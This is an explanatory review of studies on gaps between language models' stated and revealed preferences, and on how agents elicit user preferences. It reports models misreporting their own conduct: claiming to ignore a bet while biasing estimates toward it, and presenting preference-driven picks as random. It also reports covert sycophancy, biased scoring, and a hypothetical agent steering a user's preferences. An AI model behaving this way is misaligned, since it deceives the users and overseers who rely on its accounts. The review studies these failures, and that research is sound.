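A model can describe its preferences consistently and still act on different ones. Developers may ask a model how it weighs missed diagnoses against false alarms so they can predict its decisions, or a principal may tell it which weights to use. Experiments have found that models' decisions can depart from the stated weights in both cases, although some of the measured gaps come from how researchers designed the tests.

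### General principles and particular cases

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' answers to general questions with their choices in particular scenarios. They wrote 23 general questions on subjects such as morality, risk and fairness, and paired each with several scenarios that varied one detail at a time. Asked whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, GPT-4.1 answered yes. It also chose to swerve an autonomous car into one person to save five pedestrians, but not into two people to save the same five.

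Gu and colleagues measured the gap by asking the models ten paraphrases of each general question and recording how often the answers favoured a given principle. They compared this share with the share of scenario choices that fitted the same principle. The two shares differed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave neutral answers to about 84% of the general questions but took sides in the scenarios.

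Some of these differences are not contradictions. A person can consistently accept one death to save five but reject two, because more people would die. Another general question was whether people put physical attractiveness ahead of financial success when choosing partners. The answer describes other people's behaviour, so it need not match the model's own choice. In the matching scenarios, GPT-4.1 chose the more attractive partner when it played a man called Peter and the higher earner when it played a woman called Kate. Only the character's gender and name differed, but when asked why, it cited compatibility and did not mention gender. That explanation is better evidence of a gap between how the model explains its choices and what it chooses than the average deviation is.

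Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that both kinds of question were hypothetical. The model's answers had no effect on any real car, so Gu and colleagues were really comparing two sets of stated preferences.

The size of the gap also depends on which answers a model may give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) tested 24 models on 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. The models compared the values in pairs, then chose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas that set the values against each other. The study ranked the values by each set of answers and correlated the two rankings. When models had to take a side every time, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values, because the stated ranking then left out weak preferences.

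When models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, many correlations fell to around zero or below, because few decisive choices remained. A low correlation may therefore mean that a model had no firm preference to act on.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

To get beyond hypothetical questions, Wang and colleagues had models carry out the tasks they chose. They tested 20 models from ten providers, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in three experiments:

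- **Short or long tasks.** A model chose between two versions of a task, one twice as long as the other, and completed it. Three kinds of task were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms).
- **Questions.** A model chose which of two questions to answer and then answered it. The set had 180 real questions from the website Quora. A language model wrote another 20, designed to elicit the kind of essay that models produce when they can write about anything.
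- **Professional work.** A model chose between two tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that covers 44 occupations, and began work on it.

For the same length of output, models chose the short version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. Nearly every model preferred free-writing questions to all other types, while requests for recommendations and ethical judgements ranked low for all 20 models. Among professional tasks, models preferred those from scientific and technical services to those from real estate.

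Models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome to the person asking, which Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy. Based on the fitted scores, models would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time. An agent that can choose the order in which it answers a backlog of questions might leave these until last.

More capable models had more consistent preferences. On the Quora questions, the share of triples that formed a cycle fell as models' scores on a general intelligence index rose (a correlation of −0.67). Higher-scoring models also had stronger preferences (a correlation of 0.51), meaning that their fitted choice probabilities were further from 50%. Mazeika and colleagues had found the same trends in hypothetical choices.

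Position bias explains part of the fall in cycles, since a model that favours whichever option comes first can produce cycles without having circular preferences. For two equally attractive professional tasks, the odds that Llama 3.3 70B would pick the first were 257 to 1. When Wang and colleagues left out the most biased models, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened to −0.60 for the questions and −0.25 for the professional tasks. With 13 models, the latter could easily be due to chance. Position bias affects the results for strength less, because the calculation removes the effect of position.

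Whether these choices count as revealed preferences depends on what a model gives up by doing a task. A person who converts 160 temperatures instead of 80 gives up time, but it is unclear whether a model gives up anything by producing more text. The professional tasks also stopped after 300 tokens, although the models had no information about this limit when choosing. Because each model named its choice and started work in the same reply, the experiments did not test whether an earlier statement of its preferences would have predicted that choice.

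### Preferred outcomes and effort

Principals usually give a model a task rather than a choice between two options, so its preferences would matter mainly if they affected how well it did the task. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this by offering models outcomes they had said they preferred.

They first fitted a ranking to each of seven models' choices between outcomes, using the method of Mazeika and colleagues. The outcomes were government policies or numbers of lives saved, such as 1,000 people from a particular country or 60 giant pandas. The fitted rankings predicted held-out choices with 94.4% average accuracy.

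Each model then entered writing competitions in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. It wrote pairs of entries on the same subject, one for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. The entries were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Three language models judged each pair without seeing the outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt:

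| Prompt | Compared with | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Outcome low in the ranking | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

Preferred outcomes had little or no effect on average, with a confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear gain. A direct appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of the 28, so most models could have done better, and the judges could tell when they did.

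Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the preferences were too weak to matter. The effect was no larger for pairs with a larger gap in utility, and letting the models reason before writing essays did not increase it either.

One explanation is that the rankings describe how models answer questions about outcomes and don't affect anything else. Another is that the models were already trying to write a good entry and saw no reason to try less hard for an outcome they ranked low, which is how most principals would want them to behave. The models may also have doubted that the sponsor existed.

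The harmful outcomes did make the work worse, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed outright refusals. They chose these outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so the effect may be a mild form of refusal.

According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

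Preferences may have more influence when a model's answer directly determines the outcome. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models' estimates were biased at least somewhat in the direction that favoured the good cause. In one case, the good cause would benefit from an estimate below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and gradually lowered its estimate to 36 million, though it repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was ignoring the bet.

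Stated preferences also predicted some choices that were supposed to be random. Betley and colleagues asked models which leisure activities they preferred, then separately asked them to pick one of two at random for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they had said they preferred, and mostly presented the picks as random. In a smaller exploratory experiment, models also tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, unlike the models in the writing competitions.

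### Reported costs and fitted costs

Medical decisions allow a more exact comparison of words and choices, because the preferences involved can be written as a cost for each kind of mistake. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning effort, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models read short descriptions of patients who might have structural heart disease, diabetes, a fever or colic. The procedure had four steps:

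1. The model gave the probability that the patient had the condition.
2. In response to a separate prompt, it either diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred by answering that it could not decide.
3. Yamin and colleagues found the costs that best explained its decisions, using the logit choice rule.
4. They asked the model what the costs should be and compared its answer with its decisions.

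If p is the probability of illness, the expected costs of the three actions are

diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

rule out: p × cost of a missed illness

defer: cost of deferring.

Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed illness a loss of 5 and deferring a loss of 0.5. Ruling the illness out has the lowest expected loss when its probability is below 10%, diagnosing it has the lowest above 50%, and deferring has the lowest in between. A model's decisions about many patients therefore show roughly where its thresholds lie, and the thresholds determine the ratios between the losses. The overall scale is arbitrary, as it is for any utilities fitted with the logit rule.

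Yamin and colleagues then counted how often the model chose the action with the lowest expected cost, given its own probability estimate and each set of costs. The table shows the averages over all four conditions, then without diabetes.

| Model | Reported costs | Fitted costs | Reported, no diabetes | Fitted, no diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Minimal | 24.2% | 82.2% | 32.3% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5 High | 58.0% | 74.6% | 64.0% | 72.8% |
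| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 43.7% | 66.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 59.0% | 56.6% |

Asking how bad each kind of error would be for a specific patient did not reliably help. It raised the match between stated preferences and decisions by four to six percentage points for GPT-5 Minimal and Llama, but lowered it by nine for DeepSeek-R1. All four models tended to rate a missed illness as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied.

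Yamin and colleagues scored the fitted costs on the same decisions they had used to fit them, which gives those costs an advantage in the comparison. Overfitting in the usual sense is probably a small part of that advantage, since each fit adjusts only three numbers, too few to encode the answers for many different patients.

The three fitted numbers can simply reflect a habit, though. In some conditions the models almost always deferred, and a deferral cost near zero will match nearly all such decisions whatever the model's priorities are. This probably explains the result for GPT-5 Minimal on diabetes, where the fitted costs matched 98.6% of decisions and the reported costs matched none. Excluding diabetes, the gap between the match rates of the fitted and reported costs falls from 58 to 44 percentage points for GPT-5 Minimal and from 17 to 9 for GPT-5 High. For Llama, the reported costs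 match slightly more decisions than the fitted ones. That can happen because the fit maximises the probability of the observed choices, not the number of choices matched.

The published match rates cannot show exactly how much of the remaining gap comes from reusing the decisions. Fitting the costs to one group of patients and testing them on another would measure this.

The two prompts also asked about different things. The cost prompt asked what the costs "should be" when designing a system to support clinical decisions, and it described deferral as a decision to run further tests. The decision prompt mentioned no tests and asked only whether the model could decide. A model could have answered both sensibly and still scored badly. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a difference between what a model recommends and what it does, rather than a failure to know its own priorities.

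Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested four small models, each with and without reasoning, on choices between two drugs, policies or software products. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, safety, adherence and durability. Freedman and Toni fitted a logit model to the choices on 400 problems and, to avoid reusing decisions, tested it on 100 new ones. It predicted 80.4% of the new choices correctly, so preferences fitted to some decisions can predict others.

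The models also named one attribute as having mattered most in each choice, but it had the largest fitted influence only 61.0% of the time. Many of the mismatches were close calls. The mismatch rate was 42% in the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest in influence, compared with 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

Freedman and Toni took 314 cases where the fitted attribute differed from the one the model had named, and removed one attribute at a time from the descriptions to see which account was more accurate. Removing the fitted attribute changed the model's choice in 59.2% of cases, compared with 36.0% for the named attribute. This is stronger evidence against the self-reports than a mismatch alone, because it tests whether the decision changes when the supposed reason for it is removed.

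Models may describe their preferences better in other settings. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned models to give randomly chosen weights to the features of options such as condos, so the researchers knew roughly which weights a model should report. The paper concluded that language models can describe the complex processes behind their decisions.

### Preferences supplied in the prompt

A principal can also tell a model which preferences to use. Yamin and colleagues stated the costs of errors in the prompt, collected new decisions and fitted costs to those decisions. They measured, in doublings, how far the fitted costs moved toward the stated ones. If the fitted cost of a missed illness starts at twice that of a false alarm and the prompt sets it at eight times, reaching four times counts as halfway because it is one of the two doublings needed.

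The fitted ratios usually moved in the right direction but often missed the target. GPT-5 High was the most likely to land close to it, GPT-5 Minimal to fall short, and Llama to overshoot. The ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 High and 25% for GPT-5 Minimal, and did so most often for DeepSeek-R1. A hospital that told one of these models to treat a missed illness as ten times worse than a false alarm would still need to check the model's decisions.

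Yamin and colleagues also predicted how much each prompt would reduce the total cost of a model's decisions if the model adopted the stated costs exactly. The correlation between predicted and actual reductions was 0.56, and it rose to 0.91 when they used the costs fitted to the new decisions. They conclude that the shortfall came largely from models adopting the stated costs imperfectly. The 0.91 correlation has the same weakness as the match rates, because the costs were fitted to the same decisions whose results they were used to predict.

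In one version, the prompt included the model's own estimate of the chance of illness, taken from a separate conversation. The models became more decisive, and the fitted cost of deferring rose relative to the cost of a false alarm. The fitted costs also matched 85% to 100% of the models' decisions, up from 61% to 82%. These changes occurred even though the model had produced the estimate from the same description of the patient.

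Yamin and colleagues take this to mean that stating a probability changes a model's effective preferences. Alternatively, the models may not have fully used their estimates until these were written down, in which case the costs fitted to the earlier decisions were partly wrong. Yamin and colleagues found that adding random errors to the estimates barely affected the fitted costs, but that check would not detect a consistent difference between the probability a model reports and the one its decisions reflect.

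Adding a forecast to an instruction can change both what an agent believes and how willing it is to act without asking. For example, if a traveller mentions a 20% chance of missing a connection, the agent may become more or less willing to book without checking first.

Instructing a model to follow a ranking can also fail. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking of the 16 values as a standing instruction for the dilemmas. A few models' choices moved closer to the ranking, but many others', including the Claude models', moved further from it. Liu and colleagues had earlier found an improvement of about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

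A ranking is also an ambiguous instruction. Putting truthfulness above privacy, for example, leaves open whether a trivial lie is acceptable to prevent a serious breach of privacy. Some choices that departed from the ranking may have been reasonable interpretations of it.

Betley and colleagues asked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to score texts labelled with the names of different models, though one model had written them all. Both agents gave higher scores to texts attributed to more capable models. Telling the agents to rate fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

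## How can an agent learn what a person prefers?

Ellis and Huang tested whether past choices or written instructions are the better guide for an agent. They had 267 people choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, received a person's 13 choices, and another received only the instructions. Both then predicted what the person would choose in 13 new pairs. Either agent's choices could determine the person's bonus, so people had a reason to write clearly.

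The agent with the choices predicted 74% of the new choices correctly, compared with 71% for the agent with the instructions and 65% for an agent that knew nothing about the person. Two observed choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions if they came from difficult pairs or from pairs designed to reveal the Allais pattern. Two choices from easy pairs raised accuracy only to 68%, because most people answer those pairs the same way.

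Ellis and Huang attribute the gap to the difficulty of putting preferences into words. They gave Claude each person's 13 choices and the same writing task, and an agent using Claude's instructions predicted 73% of the new choices. Written instructions can therefore convey almost as much information as the choices. But Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's, and may have worked partly by summarising the choices. The results also depended on which model wrote the instructions. Those written by GPT-5.4 did no better than people's, but GPT-5.4 predicted 74% of choices when it used Claude's.

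Choices were the better guide for 46% of people and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. The gap in accuracy between the two was larger for people whose choices broke the independence axiom in the way Allais described. Each person could show up to four such patterns, and those who showed none were about equally predictable from either source. Each additional pattern was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for instructions and 2.6 for choices. This may be because someone who maximises expected utility only has to describe how much different amounts of money matter to them, while someone who gives special weight to certainty must also describe how they treat probabilities.

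People were poor judges of which source suited them. When they had to pick one of the two agents, 56% picked the more accurate one (excluding ties), which is not clearly better than chance. An agent could use both sources, but it would have to decide which to trust when they conflict. In such cases, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%.

Lotteries suit learning from choices because a few numbers describe each option completely, and the new pairs closely resembled the old ones. Flights differ in many more ways. A traveller's last 13 bookings may include no overnight layovers, whereas the traveller could rule them out in one sentence.

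### What a question is worth

Two choices could replace a whole set of instructions only when they came from informative pairs, so an agent that can ask questions needs a way to compare them. Suppose a traveller has one of two equally likely tastes, and an agent must book flight A or flight B:

| Traveller's taste | Value of flight A | Value of flight B |
|---|---|---|
| Cares most about the fare | 10 | 6 |
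| Cares most about the layover | 0 | 8 |
| Average | 5 | 7 |

Without asking, the agent should book B, for an expected value of 7. If a question would reveal the traveller's taste, the agent could book A for the first kind of traveller and B for the second, which raises the expected value to 9. The question is therefore worth 2. This is its value of information, which *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) defines for a question q as

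V(q) = Σ P(r) × max E[U(x) | r] − max E[U(x)],

where the sum runs over the possible replies r, and each maximum is over the options x.

Now suppose the reply is right only 80% of the time. After the reply "fare", flight A has an expected value of 8 and flight B of 6.4, so the agent books A. After "layover", the values are 2 and 7.6, so it books B. The two replies are equally likely, so the expected value is 7.8 and the question is worth 0.8. If replies were right less than two thirds of the time, the agent should book B whatever the traveller said, and the question would have no value.

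A wrong assumption about noise in the replies can make asking harmful. If the agent believes that replies are right 80% of the time but the true figure is 60%, it will still book A after the reply "fare". The average value then falls to 6.6, less than the agent would get by booking B without asking.

Many systems instead choose questions by expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the person's preferences. They measure uncertainty as entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility. Two equally likely tastes have an entropy of one bit. As *Learning to Ask Informative Questions* (2024) explains, the most informative yes-or-no question splits the possibilities into equal halves and gains one bit. In the flight example, a perfect reply gains one bit and an 80% reliable one gains 0.28. A 60% reliable reply still gains 0.03 bits, even though it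 should never change the booking.

The two measures can differ much more than that. If both flights have window and aisle seats available, asking which the traveller prefers could gain a full bit of information without helping the agent choose a flight. Picking the question whose answer is hardest to predict is an even cruder method. *BED-LLM* (2025) gives the example of trying to find out which films someone likes by asking for their favourite ice cream, which is hard to guess but reveals nothing about films.

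A fact may not be worth asking about even if it affects how good the outcome will be. One task in *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) is to plan a blend of sweets. Learning the current price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend. An agent that judges questions one at a time can also miss useful ones. In another task, planning shared rides, a 25-minute limit on each ride makes no difference on its own but changes the best plan once the agent knows the other missing facts.

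Tang and colleagues used 43 such tasks to test whether four frontier models asked about what mattered. They paired facts that changed the best plan with similar-sounding facts that did not. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32% to 41% of the others, so they barely distinguished between them. Most of the missing facts were operating conditions, such as when a vehicle had to return, and only 9% changed the goal itself. The results therefore reflect how well models ask questions in general more than how well they learn preferences.

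An agent can do better by explicitly estimating the value of information. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built REVOIR, which uses a language model to propose several interpretations of a request, simulate the user's answers to possible questions, and score the actions that would follow. In household tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of simulated users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also subtracts a penalty for asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, similarly weigh the expected benefit of a question against the effort it demands of the user.

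### From conversation to an explicit belief

A simpler approach is to let a language model choose its own questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) called this generative active task elicitation (GATE) in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. GPT-4 interviewed people for up to five minutes about which articles they would read, when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, or which email addresses a website should accept. It asked yes-or-no questions, open-ended questions or questions about invented examples, depending on the experimental condition. It then used the transcript to predict the person's judgements of new cases.

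The experiment had 388 participants, some of whom wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of being interviewed. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than these paragraphs on all three topics, though the study was too small to confirm the difference for the one about stealing bread. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing. But GATE keeps no explicit record of what it has learned, so nobody can check how uncertain it is about a particular preference or why it asked a question.

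PEBOL adds such a record. In Austin, Korikov and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation*, the system describes its belief about each item's utility by a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. Both numbers start at 1, which makes every utility equally plausible. PEBOL then repeats four steps:

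1. It picks an item that looks promising or uncertain. One method draws a random utility from each item's distribution and picks the item with the highest draw.
2. A language model writes a yes-or-no question about one feature of that item.
3. A second model estimates how well each item's description fits the user's answer, as a number w from 0 to 1.
4. PEBOL adds w to the item's first number and 1 − w to its second. The expected utility is the first number divided by their sum.

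Suppose a user says yes to children's films, and the second model gives *The Lion King* a fit of 0.9 and *Titanic* a fit of 0.1. The expected utility of *The Lion King* then rises from 0.5 to 0.63, and that of *Titanic* falls from 0.5 to 0.37.

Austin and colleagues tested PEBOL on simulated users who each wanted one of 100 items. The score was one divided by the item's position in the recommendations, or zero if the item was outside the top ten. After ten questions about restaurants, PEBOL averaged 0.27, compared with 0.17 for Gemini Pro asking its own questions. The advantage was much smaller for films (0.18 against 0.15) and recipes (0.17 against 0.16).

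PEBOL's beliefs cannot distinguish a user who has contradicted themselves from one who likes an item moderately. If one answer fits an item perfectly and the next rules it out, both of the item's numbers become 2. Its expected utility returns to 0.5, with more confidence than before the first question.

### How GUIDE combines different kinds of answer

Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues (2026) designed GUIDE, a system that can detect such conflicts and ask about them, and applied it to choosing investment portfolios. GUIDE scores each portfolio on several dimensions, such as risk and income, by combining measured features like volatility and fees. It then calculates the portfolio's utility by multiplying each score by the weight the user gives that dimension and adding the results.

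GUIDE does not know the weights, so it keeps 200 guesses, each a complete set of weights with a probability attached. Every answer changes those probabilities. If an answer is more likely under one guess than another, the first guess gains probability at the expense of the second. This common procedure lets GUIDE combine several kinds of answer:

- **Comparisons.** The user picks one of two portfolios, and GUIDE assumes the choice follows the logit rule with a precision of 2. Suppose one guess gives a safe portfolio a utility of 0.8 and a risky one 0.3, and another guess gives them the reverse. A choice of the safe portfolio has a probability of 73% under the first guess and 27% under the second. If the guesses started out equally likely, those figures become their new probabilities.
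- **Free text.** A language model reads a statement such as "I love volatility" and scores how strongly it bears on each dimension, and in which direction. GUIDE turns the scores into a change in the probabilities and caps its size, so that one emphatic sentence cannot outweigh everything else.
- **Rules.** The user may set a limit, such as "nothing above 40% risk". A soft rule makes guesses that violate it less likely, in proportion to GUIDE's confidence in the rule and the size of the violation. With a confidence of 0.8 and a violation of 0.5, a guess's probability is multiplied by exp(−2 × 0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.45, before all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. A hard rule leaves the guesses alone and removes portfolios from the final recommendation.

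A user's comparisons can conflict with their stated rules. For example, an investor might set the 40% limit but keep choosing riskier portfolios. GUIDE searches for a portfolio that ranks highly under its current guesses but breaks a stated rule. It can then prompt the user to say whether the limit is absolute or only a tendency, and where exactly it lies. If the user's choices systematically break a hard rule, GUIDE demotes it to a soft one. It can also promote a soft rule that the user's answers support.

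Users may care about something that none of the dimensions covers. GUIDE starts with a discovery phase in which a language model proposes new dimensions, and it can add more later. It accepts a proposal only if the dimension corresponds to measured features of the portfolios, covers something new, and does not combine conflicting features. Investor survey data supply starting estimates of the weights, and a developer can inspect and edit the patterns drawn from those data.

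GUIDE chooses questions by calculating each candidate's information gain, which is how much it would reduce uncertainty about the ranking of all the portfolios. A question therefore scores higher if it helps distinguish the 40th portfolio from the 41st, even though that cannot affect the recommendation. GUIDE then adjusts the scores to avoid repeatedly asking one type of question.

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE on five simulated investors choosing from 75 portfolios, with 50 runs for each. The table shows the average utility lost by taking the recommended portfolio instead of the best one. OPEN is an earlier system that asks only for comparisons.

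| System | After 1 answer | After 5 answers | After 15 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.455 |
| PEBOL | 0.651 | 0.461 | 0.348 |
| GUIDE, comparisons only, no discovery | 0.444 | 0.237 | 0.081 |
| GUIDE, comparisons only, with discovery | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.027 |
| GUIDE, all question types | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.081 |

Discovering what the investor cared about made the largest difference among the versions of GUIDE. The survey data alone made almost no difference, since a version with neither the data nor discovery lost 0.442 after one answer. Mixing question types helped slightly at first but hurt later. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that late questions of a different type disturbed estimates that were already good.

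The comparison with the older systems is uneven because GUIDE ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the others ran on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. The simulated investors also suited GUIDE's assumptions. Each had fixed weights and a utility formula of the same additive form, so the experiment could not show how well GUIDE handles people who contradict themselves.

### Training models to ask under a limit

A system like GUIDE needs an explicit list of options and features. Another approach is to train a language model to ask good questions directly, by hiding information from the model and rewarding it for recovering that information.

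Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, started with complete descriptions of people's tastes in films. They removed one piece of information at a time, from the most specific to the most general, and trained a version of Google's Gemma to ask the question that would restore each piece. The trained model asked about broad subjects such as genre first, then about details such as special effects. With up to ten questions, the overlap between the recovered and original profiles rose from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE, a measure of shared wording. A high score means that the model learned a lot about the user, but it may not recommend better films as a result.

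In *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) trained a model on coding tasks, rewarding it for programs that passed tests and limiting the average number of questions it could ask per task. Their method penalizes questions, and the penalty rises when the model exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below. Before training, the model asked 0.86 questions per task, and its programs passed 69% of the tests on average. Training with a limit of 0.75 improved the pass rate by 6 to 7 percentage points, even though the model asked fewer questions. A limit of 0.25 or less made the results worse than before training, and raising the limit above 1 did not improve them further.

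Some of that improvement may have come from better programming. In tasks where the trained and untrained models each asked exactly one question, the trained model's pass rate was still 7 percentage points higher. The trained model may have asked a better question, written better code from the same answer, or both.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) more clearly isolated the effect of asking questions. They hid up to 15 details from detailed descriptions of photographs and rewarded Qwen3-8B for the share it recovered by questioning a simulated user. With one question allowed per hidden detail, training raised that share from 28% to 78%. When no questions were allowed, the trained and untrained models both recovered about 14%, so the improvement came from the questions rather than better guessing. They also tested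 their model with people.

In the human study, 76 people tried to get an image generator to reproduce a picture they could see, and they could stop answering questions at any time. They answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture with the trained model and 4.9 with the original, and the trained model's images improved more after the conversation. The trained model's questions were longer and drew longer answers, so people read and wrote more words in total, but they finished in 440 seconds instead of 534.

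Models that practised with simulated users who might lose patience had no clear advantage with impatient simulated users later. Trained models also tended to stop asking questions too early when they could decide how many to ask.

### Errors, omissions and repeated mistakes

Each method makes an assumption, sometimes an unstated one, about how answers can go wrong:

| Method | Assumption about answers |
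|---|---|
| GATE | No explicit error rate. GPT-4 weighs up the whole conversation when it predicts a judgement. |
| PEBOL | Answers are independent of one another, and a favourable one is more likely the more the user likes an item. |
| GUIDE | Comparisons follow the logit rule, statements have a limited effect, and rules carry a level of confidence. |
| REVOIR | A language model scores how well each interpretation fits what the user has said. |
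| Trained questioners | Simulated users answer from a complete description, and in some versions may stop early. |

When Austin and colleagues replaced a quarter or half of the simulated users' answers with random ones, at least one version of PEBOL still beat both language models in every domain. Purely random errors like these tend to cancel out over many questions.

Repeating a question does not cancel errors that have a common cause. Suppose an agent assumes that each reply is right 80% of the time and asks a traveller about the fare and the layover twice, in slightly different words. If the errors are independent, two matching replies raise its confidence to 94%. But if the traveller misunderstood "layover" both times, the second reply added no information. An agent that asks another language model to stand in for the user faces the same problem, since a model's price judgements can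 be wrong in the same direction every time.

People also leave out information that an agent needs. Tang and colleagues collected 79 sessions in which 19 people worked with a planning agent. When the agent proposed a faulty plan, 43% of people's replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from a standard simulated user. An agent trained with such a simulator may learn to treat silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. Pranav M R and colleagues nevertheless found that training with simulated users helped real ones, so a simulator can be useful without being accurate in every respect.

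### Preferences that form along the way

These methods mostly assume that a person already has preferences for the agent to uncover. Montazeralghaem and colleagues' simulated users replied "No Preference" when their profile had no answer, but a real person who had never considered the question might form a preference on the spot. The agent couldn't distinguish that answer from a long-held view.

One participant in the study by Li and colleagues wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". The participant may have forgotten about universities, or may have had no view until seeing the example. In either case, the later answer is a better guide to what the participant prefers.

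Most methods for updating beliefs give later answers the same weight as earlier ones. Multiplying probabilities gives the same result in any order, and GUIDE logs every response so that it never loses early evidence. Suppose the traveller says twice that the fare matters most, then sees an itinerary with a 26-hour layover and says that the layover matters most. If the agent assumes that each reply is right 80% of the time, it will still put an 80% probability on the fare. It will book flight A, which it expects to be worth 8 but is now worth 0 to the traveller. Giving recent answers more weight would fix this case, but it would also make the agent more sensitive to the wording of its last question.

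Questions may change preferences as well as reveal them. The formula for the value of information assumes that asking leaves the traveller's tastes unchanged. If the wording of a question could lead the traveller to care about the fare, the agent could achieve a value of 10 instead of 8. An agent that maximised the value it expected after the conversation would then have a reason to steer the traveller's preferences.

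Li and colleagues looked for this kind of influence by comparing the judgements of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had written a paragraph instead, and saw no difference. That is reassuring about short interviews, but the test compared group averages, so shifts in opposite directions would cancel out. Writing a paragraph can itself lead people to form preferences. GPT-4 was also prompted to ask informative questions, without any training that rewarded it for making people easier to satisfy.

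Training with simulated users whose preferences are fixed gives a model no opportunity to learn to steer those preferences, but it also gives the model no practice in noticing when a user changes their mind. Pranav M R and colleagues did not test this in their human study either, because participants could look at the target picture throughout. They say future experiments need to cover preferences that evolve during the conversation.

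GUIDE has a safeguard that could help. Before making a recommendation, it presents the comparisons most likely to change that recommendation. If the recommendation does change, it resumes asking questions. A travel agent could likewise show the traveller the cheapest ticket, with its 26-hour layover, beside the next-best one before buying either.

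## What should an agent do when preferences leave a choice open?

An agent may show a traveller the cheapest ticket and the fastest one, and the traveller may say that neither is better. If the traveller has no ranking of the two, further questions about them will not produce one. The agent still has to pick a ticket, suggest a change to the request or leave the decision to the traveller.

### Several utility functions at once

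A single utility function cannot represent a preferential gap, because for any two numbers, either one is higher or they are equal. Economists therefore use a set of utility functions. One option is at least as good as another if every function in the set gives it at least as high a utility, and it is better if at least one function also gives it a higher utility. If each option has a higher utility than the other under some function in the set, the pair is unranked.

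In 1962 Robert Aumann studied expected utility without the completeness axiom. He showed that a single utility function can agree with every preference the chooser has, but it also ranks pairs the chooser leaves unranked. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set of functions avoids this problem. If preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity, there is a set of utility functions such that p ≽ q exactly when every function in the set gives p at least as high an expected utility as q.

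Suppose the traveller has one utility function for saving money and another for saving time, and can choose from three tickets:

| Ticket | Utility for money | Utility for time |
|---|---|---|
| A: cheap, long layover | 10 | 0 |
| B: expensive, short layover | 0 | 10 |
| C: in between | 4 | 4 |

No ticket is better than any other. Even if a $20 discount raised A's utility for money to 10.2, A would still not be better than B, so A and B form a preferential gap.

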